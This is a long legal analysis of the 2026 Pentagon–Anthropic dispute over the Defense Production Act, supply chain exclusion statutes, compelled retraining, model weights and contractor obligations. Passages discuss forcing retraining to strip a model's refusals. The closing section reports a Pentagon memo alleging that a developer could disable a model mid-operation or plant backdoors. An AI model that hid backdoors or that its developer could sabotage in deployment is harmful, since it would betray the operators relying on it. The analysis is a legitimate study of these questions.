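Deleting the usage restrictions from a contract would not guarantee the Pentagon a model that follows its instructions. The model itself might still refuse requests, and the provider may have to train a new version to remove those refusals.

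Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture, which would be forced retraining. But the known negotiations were about contract language, and the threat in the California court's record was to compel services without the restrictions. The record does not show that the Pentagon had decided to order a different model.

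The main question is whether the government can use the Act to make a company produce something it does not ordinarily make. Rozenshtein writes that James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read the Act as allowing this. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it intended that, and it did not.

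The government could argue that the Act's definition of "services" includes retraining a model. The definition covers the "development" of a critical technology item. According to the text reprinted by Justia, a legal reference site, such an item is a material that uses or derives from a critical technology. The president can designate a technology as critical by finding it essential to the national defense, so he could designate advanced AI models and describe retraining them as a development service.

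That argument shows that retraining can be a service, but not that Anthropic must provide it if it does not already retrain models for customers. Courts also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find vast government powers in ambiguous statutes. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine would make forced retraining harder to defend, though he acknowledges that the Act plainly authorizes some compulsion.

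The closest comparison he finds is the FBI's effort in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, including by writing custom software. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders to support their own jurisdiction. A magistrate judge in New York refused in one case, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act gives the government a stronger basis because it expressly allows compulsion, but a judge might still hesitate to read it as letting the government make a company build something at odds with its own product.

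A provider that sells custom training would find it harder to refuse. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security customers, so the government could argue that it already adapts models for the military. Anthropic could reply that it has adapted models within its own limits and has never sold training that removes them. The regulation offers some support for a distinction of this kind, because it treats a "minor variation in size or design" before production starts as part of the same rated order, but treats a change that significantly alters the supplier's schedule as a new order. A small adjustment to a model might count as a minor variation, but months of retraining and testing probably would not.

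The Act's priority power also excludes employment contracts. The government could order the company to retrain a model, but it could not use a rated order to make particular researchers stay and do the work.

### The model's weights

If the Pentagon had the weights, it could run the model on its own machines and try to remove refusals without Anthropic's researchers. But to get the weights, it would have to demand the company's most valuable asset.

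The provider's best protection is the exception for items produced only for its own use, provided it has not sold its weights in the past two years. If it has sold them, the exception only caps its duty at the amount sold. That cap makes sense for machine parts but not for weights, because a company can copy the same file any number of times.

The parties would also dispute what counts as a sale. A model provider may place its weights on a cloud company's machines to serve customers there. The government could argue that the provider has already supplied the weights to someone else. The provider would answer that it sold access to a service and gave the cloud company the weights only to run that service. The provider seems to have the better argument if the cloud company cannot sell the weights or copy them for its own purposes. A provider that regularly licenses its weights to customers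 would have much less protection, and one that publishes them for anyone to download has little left to withhold.

An order for weights would also resemble a requisition of property, a power that Congress let expire in 1953. The government would call it a compulsory sale of a copy. A court would have to decide whether the power to make a company accept orders covers an asset the company has never offered for sale.

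### A hypothetical order for computing capacity

The rules are much clearer when the government wants computing capacity. Suppose a hypothetical cloud company has 20,000 accelerators, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Commercial customers have reserved 15,000 under unrated contracts, and 5,000 are free. The Pentagon sends a DO-rated order for 6,000 accelerators for 90 days, starting in four weeks.

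The company must normally accept the rated order, because a conflict with unrated orders is not a valid reason to refuse. It can supply the 5,000 free accelerators and must find 1,000 more. If reservations for 1,000 end before the start date, it can use those without displacing anyone, though it may have to turn away customers who want to renew. Otherwise, it must take 1,000 from existing customers. The regulation does not specify which unrated customers must lose capacity, so the company could cut every reservation by about 7 percent or take all 1,000 from one customer.

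The displaced customer could be a model provider. A company like Anthropic can refuse an order for computing power if it does not rent any out, but its cloud supplier does and so cannot refuse. The Pentagon could therefore delay a model provider's next training run by sending an order only to the provider's cloud supplier.

The cloud company might try to rent the missing 1,000 accelerators from a competitor and pass the Pentagon's rating along. The competitor could refuse, because a supplier may reject a rated order from a private company that performs the same service itself. The cloud company also couldn't freely use the rating to buy new accelerators ahead of other buyers. The regulation requires specific authority to use a rating for plant expansion or production equipment, and the new chips might fall into one of those categories.

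The result changes if some of the reserved capacity is already under rated orders. Suppose earlier DO orders cover 14,500 of the 15,000 accelerators and commercial customers have the other 500. The company has 5,500 available for the new DO order, so it must reject the order as written and offer the earliest date on which it can supply all 6,000. If the new order has a DX rating, it outranks the earlier DO orders, so the company must accept it and take the remaining 500 accelerators it needs from those orders.

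The company may insist on its usual deposit and apply the acceptable-use rules that all its customers accept. It may also refuse a service it does not perform, such as installing the accelerators at a military base. It cannot charge the Pentagon more than it would charge other customers for a comparable order. A 90-day rental should be compared with another customer's 90-day rental, not with a three-year contract that carries a large discount. The Pentagon may not use a rated order to get more capacity than it needs, or to get capacity before it needs it.

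A company that trains its own models could try to protect the accelerators it uses for that work from rated orders. Suppose it owns 20,000 of the same kind, uses 12,000 itself and has never rented out more than 8,000. The exception for items produced or acquired for a supplier's own use suggests it would have to accept rated orders for no more than 8,000. But the government could argue that the company sells computing services rather than chips, and that the exception does not protect machines it merely prefers to use itself.

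In the original example, assume that everyone pays $3 an hour for each accelerator. The Pentagon's order is then worth about $38.9 million. The cloud company loses no revenue on the 1,000 accelerators the Pentagon takes from other customers, because the Pentagon pays the same rate. The company also earns an additional $32.4 million from the 5,000 that were idle.

The displaced customers lose 2.16 million accelerator-hours. If they can rent replacements for $4 an hour, they pay about $2.2 million more than planned. If they cannot find any, the delay could cost them much more. Section 4557 shields the cloud company from damages for failures that result from complying with the order, so the loss falls mainly on customers who never dealt with the Pentagon.

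### A general allocation of chips or cloud time

The government could go further and decide how much computing capacity each group of users gets. For example, it could reserve 30 percent of the country's newest accelerators for defense work and divide the rest among hospitals, AI companies and other buyers. It used this kind of power during the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, but Baker found that the government has barely used it since.

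For chips, the government would have to make the § 4511(b) findings. A long waiting list would help show scarcity, but it would not prove that rated orders were insufficient to meet military needs.

It is less certain whether the findings are required for cloud time, because § 4511(b) refers only to the general distribution of a "material". The government could argue that cloud time is a service, so no findings are required. A cloud company could answer that the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, and that renting chips by the hour is such a service. The company's reading is more convincing, because the government's would let it avoid the findings by controlling access to the chips instead of their sale.

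A company would have less room to refuse a valid allocation order from Commerce than a rated order, because the allocation rule lists no optional grounds for rejection. A company that cannot comply fully must notify Commerce immediately and comply as far as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order.

### Is forced retraining compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express messages they reject. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that forcing Anthropic to retrain its model would do this. If a company's choices about what a model should say or refuse are editorial choices, an order to remove the model's limits on weapons and surveillance would compel the company to express values it opposes.

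The Supreme Court has given model providers some support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognized that a platform can engage in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even with algorithms. But several justices questioned how far that principle extends. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. A model provider could answer that its employees make expressive choices when they decide which behavior to reward in training.

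In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not force a website designer to create wedding sites with messages she opposed. Anthropic could compare its researchers to that designer, since they too would have to create something expressive. The government would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which upheld a law that pressured law schools to allow military recruiters on campus. The Court held that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that nobody would assume the schools agreed with the recruiters.

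The government's position is stronger when the model performs a military task and the public never sees its output. A model that sorts sensor data or chooses a route for a drone does not obviously express its maker's opinions. Anthropic would have a better argument if an order made its employees write new principles for the model and train it to defend them in conversation. Courts have not settled the question. Apple made a similar argument about writing code in one of the iPhone cases, but the FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before the judge ruled.

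Even if forced retraining is compelled speech, the government could try to justify it by showing that it had a compelling need and no less restrictive way to meet it. The Pentagon would struggle to show that it had to make Anthropic create a suitable model if another company would supply one, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

The objection is much weaker against the other demands. An order for faster access does not change what the model says. An order to drop usage restrictions changes what the customer may do with the model, although Anthropic could still object to signing terms it disagrees with. An order to hand over the weights would let the government do the retraining, so Anthropic would not have to create the new version. These objections concern what the government can compel. Whether it may punish a company for its speech is a separate question.

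### Is compelled supply a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This adds little to what a supplier already gets under an ordinary rated order, because the government or its contractor pays the usual price and courts generally measure just compensation by market value. A cloud company that receives its normal rate for 6,000 accelerators would have trouble showing that the government owed it more.

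The displaced customers would also have a weak claim to compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for a year. Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy some of that plate below the market price, and sued the government for the profit it lost. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, and so owed Omnia nothing. A customer who lost reserved cloud time would be in much the same position.

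Of the things the government could demand, model weights would support the strongest takings claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government could owe compensation if it used or disclosed them after promising confidentiality. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court applied the Takings Clause to the government's physical appropriation of personal property, in that case raisins. Together, the cases suggest that the government could not demand secret weights without paying compensation.

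Fair compensation would be hard to calculate because model weights that a company refuses to sell have no ordinary market price. If the Pentagon used one copy on a secure system, the company could keep selling access to the model, and compensation might resemble a license fee. If the weights leaked, the company could lose much of their value.

But a takings claim would probably not stop the order. If a company can sue for compensation afterward, courts normally allow the taking and determine later what the government owes. Anthropic's main objection was to what the Pentagon might do with its model, and compensation would not resolve that. To block an order, Anthropic would do better to argue that the Act did not authorize the order or that the order violated the First Amendment.

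### The 2023 reporting requirement

Before 2026, the government had used the Act to demand information from AI companies, but not to control their contract terms. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told Commerce to use the Act to collect reports on powerful AI models and large computing clusters (Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024)). The main threshold for models was training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers had to report on training activities, safety test results and protection of model weights. The order also covered compute providers, because it applied to companies that acquired or possessed very large clusters.

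The order relied on the Act's power to conduct industry surveys, not its power to place rated orders. It required companies to tell the government what they were building, but not to sell the government anything or change a model. This precedent makes it harder to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, as Rozenshtein notes, but it offers little support for forced retraining.

Commerce began with a mandatory survey and had collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers by September 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce proposes new reporting requirement for advanced AI developers*. That month, Commerce proposed a permanent system. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies that trained models or acquired clusters above the thresholds would report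 every quarter, and those with nothing to report would in some cases have to confirm that.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Republicans had criticized the reporting requirement as overreach, though it was far less coercive than the order Hegseth threatened a year later. The revocation ended Biden's instruction to Commerce but did not repeal the survey power, which a later administration could use again as long as Congress keeps it in force.

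Trump chose a voluntary system in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. He directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide which models were advanced enough for the system to cover (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Under the order's terms, the system does not authorize mandatory licensing or government approval before a company releases a model (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

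Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* nevertheless describes the 2026 order as broader than Biden's. The order may cover more activity, but companies can legally decline to take part. Republican Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but wanted Congress to make reporting mandatory by passing his bill with Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)). Such a law could give the government a reporting power written for AI, so it would not have to rely on a general survey power that Congress must keep renewing.

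## The exclusion statutes and how far they reach

Congress wrote the exclusion statutes to keep hostile hardware and software out of government systems. An official who uses one has to identify a source, normally a company, and the purchases it will be excluded from. The range of purchases largely determines how much business the company loses, because none of the statutes lets the government forbid sales to private customers for private purposes.

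The Pentagon's two letters to Anthropic relied on Section 3252 and Section 4713. A third law, 41 U.S.C. § 1323, can produce a government-wide exclusion through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), the council can recommend orders that exclude sources or products from agency purchases or remove products from agency systems.

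| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Orders under § 1323 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | The head of any executive agency, for that agency | The secretaries of homeland security and defense and the director of national intelligence, each for part of the government |
| Which purchases | Information technology for national security systems | The agency's information technology and telecommunications | Information technology and telecommunications at the agencies the order covers |
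| Cloud services | Not named, but covered if bought for a national security system | Covered, "of all types" | Covered, as under Section 4713 |
| Embedded software | Covered if bought for inclusion in such a system | Covered | Covered |
| Which contractors | Those working on such systems, and their subcontractors | Those working for the agency on covered purchases, and their subcontractors | Those working for the agencies covered, and their subcontractors |
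| Which court | A federal trial court, unless the Pentagon restricts disclosure | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under the exception for restricted disclosure, if a secretary formally limits what the Pentagon reveals about its reasons, Section 3252 bars review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". This could mean that no court may hear a bid protest (a challenge to the award of a contract), or that no court may review the exclusion at all. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon filed its whole record publicly, and the California court reviewed the designation.

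### Origins and earlier uses

Section 3252 began as a provision of an annual defense law passed in 2010. A Senate report had warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" exposed the Pentagon to attacks on its systems and networks, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in its August ruling. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Congress made the power permanent in 2018. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, Congress simplified the procedure in December 2024 and removed a limit on how far down a secretary could delegate the decision.

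The 2018 act that contains Section 4713 followed a dispute over Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and Congress then banned the products by name. The 2018 act gave all agencies a standing procedure for excluding suspect companies, so Congress would not have to pass a new law about each one. The power in Section 4713 was due to lapse after five years, but Congress extended it in 2022 and it now runs until December 31, 2033, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts § 4713*.

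It is hard to know how often agencies have used these powers. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) called Anthropic's designation the first applied to an American company. But Section 3252 lets the Pentagon withhold its reasons and tell other parties only what they need to carry out an exclusion, so earlier cases may never have become public.

The director of national intelligence reportedly issued the first published order under the § 1323 procedure in September 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. The order reportedly applied to intelligence agencies and certain highly classified systems, so most of the government could still buy from Acronis, although it is sometimes called the first government-wide order. An exclusion becomes government-wide only if all three officials with power under § 1323 issue matching orders.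 The General Services Administration must then help by removing the source or product from the purchasing contracts that agencies share.

### Which purchases and products count

Section 3252 and Section 4713 apply only to purchases whose terms already address supply chain risk. For example, if the Pentagon is buying a translation service for an intelligence system, it can exclude a bidder under Section 3252 if the solicitation includes a specification or evaluation factor on supply chain risk. It can also act under an existing contract that contains a clause on the subject. If neither the solicitation nor the contract mentions supply chain risk, the Pentagon has to add a requirement before it can use the statute. *Applicability*, a section of the Pentagon's procurement regulation, repeats these conditions.

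Section 4713 is easier to satisfy because it also covers purchases in which the agency considers supply chain risk when deciding whether a bidder is "responsible", meaning fit to hold a government contract. Contracting officers must judge a bidder's responsibility before awarding a contract, so an agency can bring most technology purchases within the statute.

The two statutes also cover different products. Section 3252 covers national security systems and items of information technology bought to be included in them, if a compromised item could endanger the system. That would include a model built into a targeting system, but probably not the same model used in a Pentagon press office. Section 4713 covers information technology generally, including cloud services, as well as the handling of certain sensitive but unclassified information on a contractor's own computers. It also covers goods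 and services with "embedded or incidental information technology", a phrase broad enough to include a truck with navigation software.

The word "incidental" has opposite effects under the two laws. The regulation for Section 3252 does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", such as an office computer whose use the contract does not require. Section 4713 covers products even when their information technology is only incidental to their purpose. A contractor that has read only the Section 3252 rules could wrongly assume that minor uses of an excluded product are safe.

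Both statutes let an agency exclude a source, but an order under § 1323 can also exclude a particular product. The council could recommend an order against one version of a model and leave the developer free to sell the others. According to Mayer Brown, the Pentagon's letters to Anthropic covered all its affiliates and every product that met the statutory definitions. Section 4713 would have allowed a narrower decision, because the agency head has to specify which purchase or class of purchases a determination covers.

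### Other ways to bar a supplier

Debarment is the usual way to bar a contractor that has behaved badly. An agency can debar a company for fraud, bribery or a serious failure to perform, usually for no more than three years. Debarment applies across the executive branch and to everything the company sells, even if its products are safe. A contractor also generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for commercial off-the-shelf items.

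Other laws ban suppliers by name. Section 889 of the defense law passed in 2018 lists five Chinese equipment makers, including Huawei and ZTE. Agencies may not buy the covered equipment or contract with a company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of any system. A defense contractor that runs its office network on Huawei equipment can therefore become ineligible for contracts, even if no government work passes through that network. Sections 3252 and 4713 have no similar rule about a contractor's private use of an excluded product.

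Starting December 23, 2027, a 2022 law, Section 5949, will bar agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from certain Chinese companies, among them the memory maker YMTC. A company that sells cloud capacity to an agency may therefore need to know who made the memory in its servers. The ban does not require anyone to remove equipment already in use when it takes effect. An agency can also grant a renewable waiver of up to two years if it cannot get a compliant product at an acceptable price and finds that the waiver would not endanger critical national security interests.

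The Pentagon also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies", those it has found to have ties to China's armed forces or defense industry. Listed companies automatically lose access to certain government contracts and financial assistance, as the D.C. Circuit observed in an August 2026 case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon could not put Anthropic on that list without finding a connection to China.

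The government's broadest power over technology companies also requires a foreign connection. Under an emergency declared in 2019, the Commerce Department can prohibit private transactions in information technology supplied by companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. It used this power in 2024 to stop Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans. Such an order can block a company's sales to private customers, which an exclusion from procurement cannot do. Section 4713 does not require a foreign connection, and it bars agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified source solely because of foreign ownership.

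### How an exclusion binds contractors

Under Section 3252 and Section 4713, an agency can refuse to let a contractor hire a particular subcontractor, or direct the contractor to exclude a source. These powers work well when the excluded company has a formal role in a project, but less well when thousands of businesses use its product under a standard license. For example, Anthropic does not obviously become a subcontractor on a missile program because an engineer there pays a monthly fee for Claude.

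A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, goes further by prohibiting a contractor from using an excluded source's products or services "as part of the performance" of a covered contract, whether or not it delivers them to the government. Contractors must include this clause in their subcontracts. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, written after the March injunction, described this clause as the main way to carry out Section 4713.

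The clause may not apply to Anthropic's designation. It enforces orders as defined in the rules for the Federal Acquisition Security Council, but the Pentagon designated Anthropic under Section 4713, which uses a separate procedure. A contractor could argue that the designation binds it only if the Pentagon sends it a direction or changes its contract. But the law firms advising contractors treated the clause as applicable, and a contractor that relied on the narrower reading would risk its government business.

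Section 4713 also lets an agency decide that a source is not responsible because of supply chain risk. A&O Shearman reads this as allowing the Pentagon to reject a contractor that relies on a designated company. The Pentagon would have the strongest case against a contractor that could not keep the excluded product out of its Pentagon work. If the Pentagon rejected a contractor for using Claude in an unrelated business, it would have to explain how that use created a supply chain risk in the purchase at hand.

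### Four test cases

#### A cloud company that hosts an excluded model

Suppose a cloud company offers the Pentagon five AI models through one service, and the Pentagon excludes the developer of one of them. Neither statute excludes the cloud company simply because it hosts that model. The Pentagon can require the company to drop the developer as a supplier, under Section 3252 for national security systems and under Section 4713 for most other Pentagon technology. The company can disable the excluded developer's model for Pentagon users and keep offering the other four.

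The provider can also keep selling all five models to banks and hospitals. Civilian agencies can still buy the excluded model, unless they have lawfully excluded it themselves, because a Section 4713 determination applies only to the agency that makes it.

The company's own use of the model is harder to classify. If its technicians use the excluded model to maintain the Pentagon's part of the cloud, that is probably use "as part of the performance", even though no Pentagon user can reach the model. If they use it to improve software that serves every customer, the answer is less clear. A company that keeps the Pentagon's systems and staff separate from its commercial business could much more easily show that it complies.

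#### A weapons contractor whose engineers write code with it

At the March hearing on the preliminary injunction, the government's lawyers agreed that the Section 3252 designation would not prohibit a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government qualified this by saying the Pentagon could still tell contractors not to use Claude this way, though that instruction would not rest on the designation.

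The answer is probably different under Section 4713. A&O Shearman warned that an aggressive reading of the contract clause could cover this use. The contractor could argue that Claude does not run in the weapon and that its own engineers review every line. The Pentagon could reply that a coding tool can introduce a flaw into a weapon, and that the clause covers use as well as delivery. The Pentagon's reading is better, because it is paying the contractor to write the software, and using a tool to write it is part of performing the contract. A contractor bound by the clause should stop using Claude for that work unless it gets a waiver.

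Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained "Anthropic-assisted work product", such as code that engineers wrote with Claude before the designation. A contractor may have to report that it used Claude, but this does not mean it must rewrite the code, because Anthropic has no continuing role in ordinary program text.

#### A contractor that uses it only for payroll

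A shipbuilder that uses Claude only to answer employees' questions about their pay is outside Section 3252. The legal definition of a national security system even leaves out many of the government's own routine business applications, and gives payroll as an example.

The shipbuilder is probably safe under Section 4713 as well, because running its payroll is not part of building a ship for the Navy. The government also told the California court that its directives would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The shipbuilder should still check what information the system handles, because the statute could cover even payroll use if the same system also processed protected Pentagon data, such as records of work on a sensitive project.

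#### An excluded compute provider that runs permitted models

Suppose the Pentagon excludes a cloud company that runs four permitted models. The models' developers remain eligible to supply the Pentagon, but they cannot use the excluded company's machines to do so. A developer that also uses another cloud company can move its Pentagon work there, but one that relies entirely on the excluded company may be unable to supply the Pentagon until it finds new capacity. Excluding one cloud company can therefore remove several developers' models from Pentagon use, while excluding one developer removes only its own.

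Training a model on the excluded company's chips is harder to classify than running it on them. If a developer trained its model on those chips last year but now runs it elsewhere, the excluded company supplies nothing during the Pentagon contract, so the clause, as A&O Shearman describes it, would not clearly cover the earlier training. If the Pentagon feared that someone had tampered with the model during training, it would do better to make a separate determination about the model's developer.

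Excluding a chip maker could have an even wider effect, because its chips may be in almost every data center the Pentagon uses. Section 4713 defines covered products to include services with embedded information technology, which is broad enough to cover cloud services that run on those chips. The Pentagon would probably have to limit the exclusion to certain systems or grant many waivers to keep its cloud services running.

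### Hegseth's ban on commercial activity

Hegseth went far beyond any of these statutes when he barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped the shipbuilder from using Claude for payroll and a caterer that served an Army base from serving lunch at Anthropic's offices. It could also have cut off Anthropic's computing supply, because Anthropic rents capacity from large cloud companies that sell to the Pentagon.

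Hegseth's ban went much further than even the restrictions Congress placed on Huawei in Section 889. Section 889 bars contractors from using certain Huawei equipment, but they can still do other business with Huawei without losing their government contracts. Hegseth's ban covered every kind of dealing, whether or not it was linked to government work, and he imposed it without an act of Congress.

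In court, the government conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. It asked the judge to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote, since he lacked the authority to order it. The California court refused. The order had come from the secretary himself, took effect immediately and had never been withdrawn. Several law firms had warned clients that they might want to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer would not agree to an injunction against the ban and said the department "will take action as needed".

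The court also noted that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban without announcing a penalty. It has wide discretion in choosing contractors, so it could quietly stop giving contracts to companies that kept working with Anthropic. This is a good reason to treat the post as an order rather than rhetoric. If the court had accepted the government's argument, Anthropic could not have challenged the ban because Hegseth had no power to issue it, yet companies could not have safely ignored it. Still, a contractor that loses a future award may struggle to prove that its dealings with Anthropic were the reason.

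### Trump's order to every agency

Trump's instruction to all agencies did not go through the § 1323 procedure, the formal route to a government-wide exclusion. Each agency head could also have considered a determination under § 4713. Instead, the civilian agencies began cutting off Anthropic on the day of his post. A State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

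The General Services Administration's response took away two convenient ways for other agencies to get Claude. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a shared government AI platform. According to Venable, it also removed the company from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.

Anthropic challenged the agencies under 5 U.S.C. § 558, which forbids agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders except "as authorized by law". Eight civilian agencies lost on this claim: Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The California court reached the same conclusion about the Pentagon, which had relied on Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation.

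The court reasoned that the law could not authorize the agencies' orders because those orders violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. It had already found that Trump's instruction punished the company for its speech and gave it no chance to respond. The § 558 ruling therefore depends heavily on those findings. If an appeals court rejected them, Anthropic would need another argument that the agencies lacked authority to stop using its products.

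The ruling left open the possibility that a president can lawfully tell agencies to stop buying from a company. Anthropic had separately argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to issue the instruction. It lost that claim because the court found that Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers. An order that gave a genuine security reason, and that agencies carried out through the proper procedures, would be a different case.

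### The 180-day removal instruction

The Pentagon's removal instruction of March 5 gave components until about September 1 to comply. The instruction covered every system and network, so Section 3252 could not have supported all of it. It also required components to remove Anthropic's products from the lists and marketplaces they use to buy technology. It applied to all contracts with defense companies and required current and future contracts to include the restriction.

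The Pentagon does not need a designation to replace one vendor's software with another's on its own computers. Sections 3252 and 4713 concern purchases and subcontracts, and neither expressly mentions removing a product from existing systems. Section 1323 expressly covers removal orders.

The Pentagon needs more than an internal memorandum to control what contractors do on their own computers, because a memorandum cannot by itself change what a private company has agreed to do. A contracting officer can enforce an existing clause or negotiate a change to the contract. For covered purchases, the Pentagon can also use Section 4713 to exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor. The phrase "all contracts" cannot extend the ban to a contractor's commercial work or restore the part of Hegseth's order that the government conceded was unlawful.

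The California court left the Pentagon free to switch vendors, so the August judgment did not require an office that had removed Claude by September 1 to reinstall it.

### What contractors had to check and certify

Under Section 3252, contractors had to check their contracts for DFARS 252.239-7018, which requires them to "mitigate supply chain risk" in what they provide to the government. The clause does not list approved measures or set reporting deadlines. Mayer Brown advised in March that continuing to use Anthropic's products on a contract with this clause might violate it, even if nobody had told the contractor to stop. After the California court set aside the designation in August, contractors no longer had a reason under Section 3252 to remove Claude.

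The clause associated with Section 4713 is more specific. Under FAR 52.204-30, a contractor must:

- check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new exclusion orders at least every three months, or when the contracting officer tells it to;
- make a "reasonable inquiry" if a new order could affect its supply chain, to find out whether it provided an excluded product to the government or used one during the contract;
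- report any such product or use to the contracting officer within three business days;
- send a plan for mitigation and corrective action within ten business days.

A reasonable inquiry covers information the company already has and does not require an outside audit. Purchase records may omit a lot of AI use, because employees can open accounts themselves and software vendors can add a model to an existing product. A contractor with thousands of engineers may need to ask vendors which models they use and staff which tools they used to write code. The three-day deadline leaves little time to argue about whether a particular use counts.

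Under a companion provision, FAR 52.204-29, a company bidding for a new contract also represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry and that, apart from items it discloses, it does not propose to provide or use anything an applicable order prohibits. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to win a contract can face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Contractors therefore had a strong reason to remove Claude even where the legal duty was uncertain.

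A contractor that cannot easily replace Claude can request a waiver for an individual program. Mayer Brown also advised contractors to document the cost and delay of replacing Claude, because a contract adjustment might cover some of the expense. The firm told them to ask their contracting officer or prime contractor about each contract, since they might receive a separate instruction even for a contract without either clause.

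Industry groups objected that the Pentagon's measures were hard to follow. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued in the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had destabilized contracting and the technology industry by failing to use established procedures. After the panel ruled for the government, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that commercial technology firms seeking defense work faced more uncertainty. Both groups represent companies that sell to the government and have an interest in lighter obligations. But they are right that the scope was unclear in March, when contractors had to reconcile Hegseth's ban on all dealings with two much narrower letters and a removal memorandum that covered every defense contract.

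## What makes a supplier a supply chain risk

Both exclusion statutes define "supply chain risk" in similar terms, as the risk that someone will interfere with a product or system to spy on it, block it or otherwise impair it. Congress wrote the Section 3252 definition in 2010 and reused much of it for Section 4713 in 2018. The small changes it made largely explain why, in the two courts' view, Anthropic met one definition but not the other.

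| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts it names | Sabotage; maliciously introducing an unwanted function | The same two, and extracting data |
| Catch-all for other acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Stages of a product's life | Design through maintenance | Design through disposal and retirement |
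| What is at risk | A national security system | Information technology products, and the information on them |
| Effects | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" |

An "adversary" is an enemy, or at least someone working against the United States, while "any person" can include a friendly American company. "Subvert" means undermine, but "manipulate" can mean either trickery or ordinary skilled handling. The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about which meaning Congress intended. The other additions matter less for AI. For example, they would help the Pentagon against a company that copied data from discarded servers.

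Both definitions require that someone do something to the product, and refusing a contract term does not change any software. The Pentagon therefore had to connect Anthropic's bargaining position to what the company might do to Claude.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2 tried to make that connection. In passages quoted by the California court, he argued first that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon, he wrote, would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", a system whose workings it could not inspect and that might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways in).

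Most of these warnings could apply to any AI company, so Michael also had to explain what was different about Anthropic. He wrote that the risk grew during the contract talks, when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when, in his account, the company asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He wrote that Anthropic then became hostile in the press and that its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He concluded that the restrictive terms would give Anthropic an "operational veto", and that this met the Section 3252 definition.

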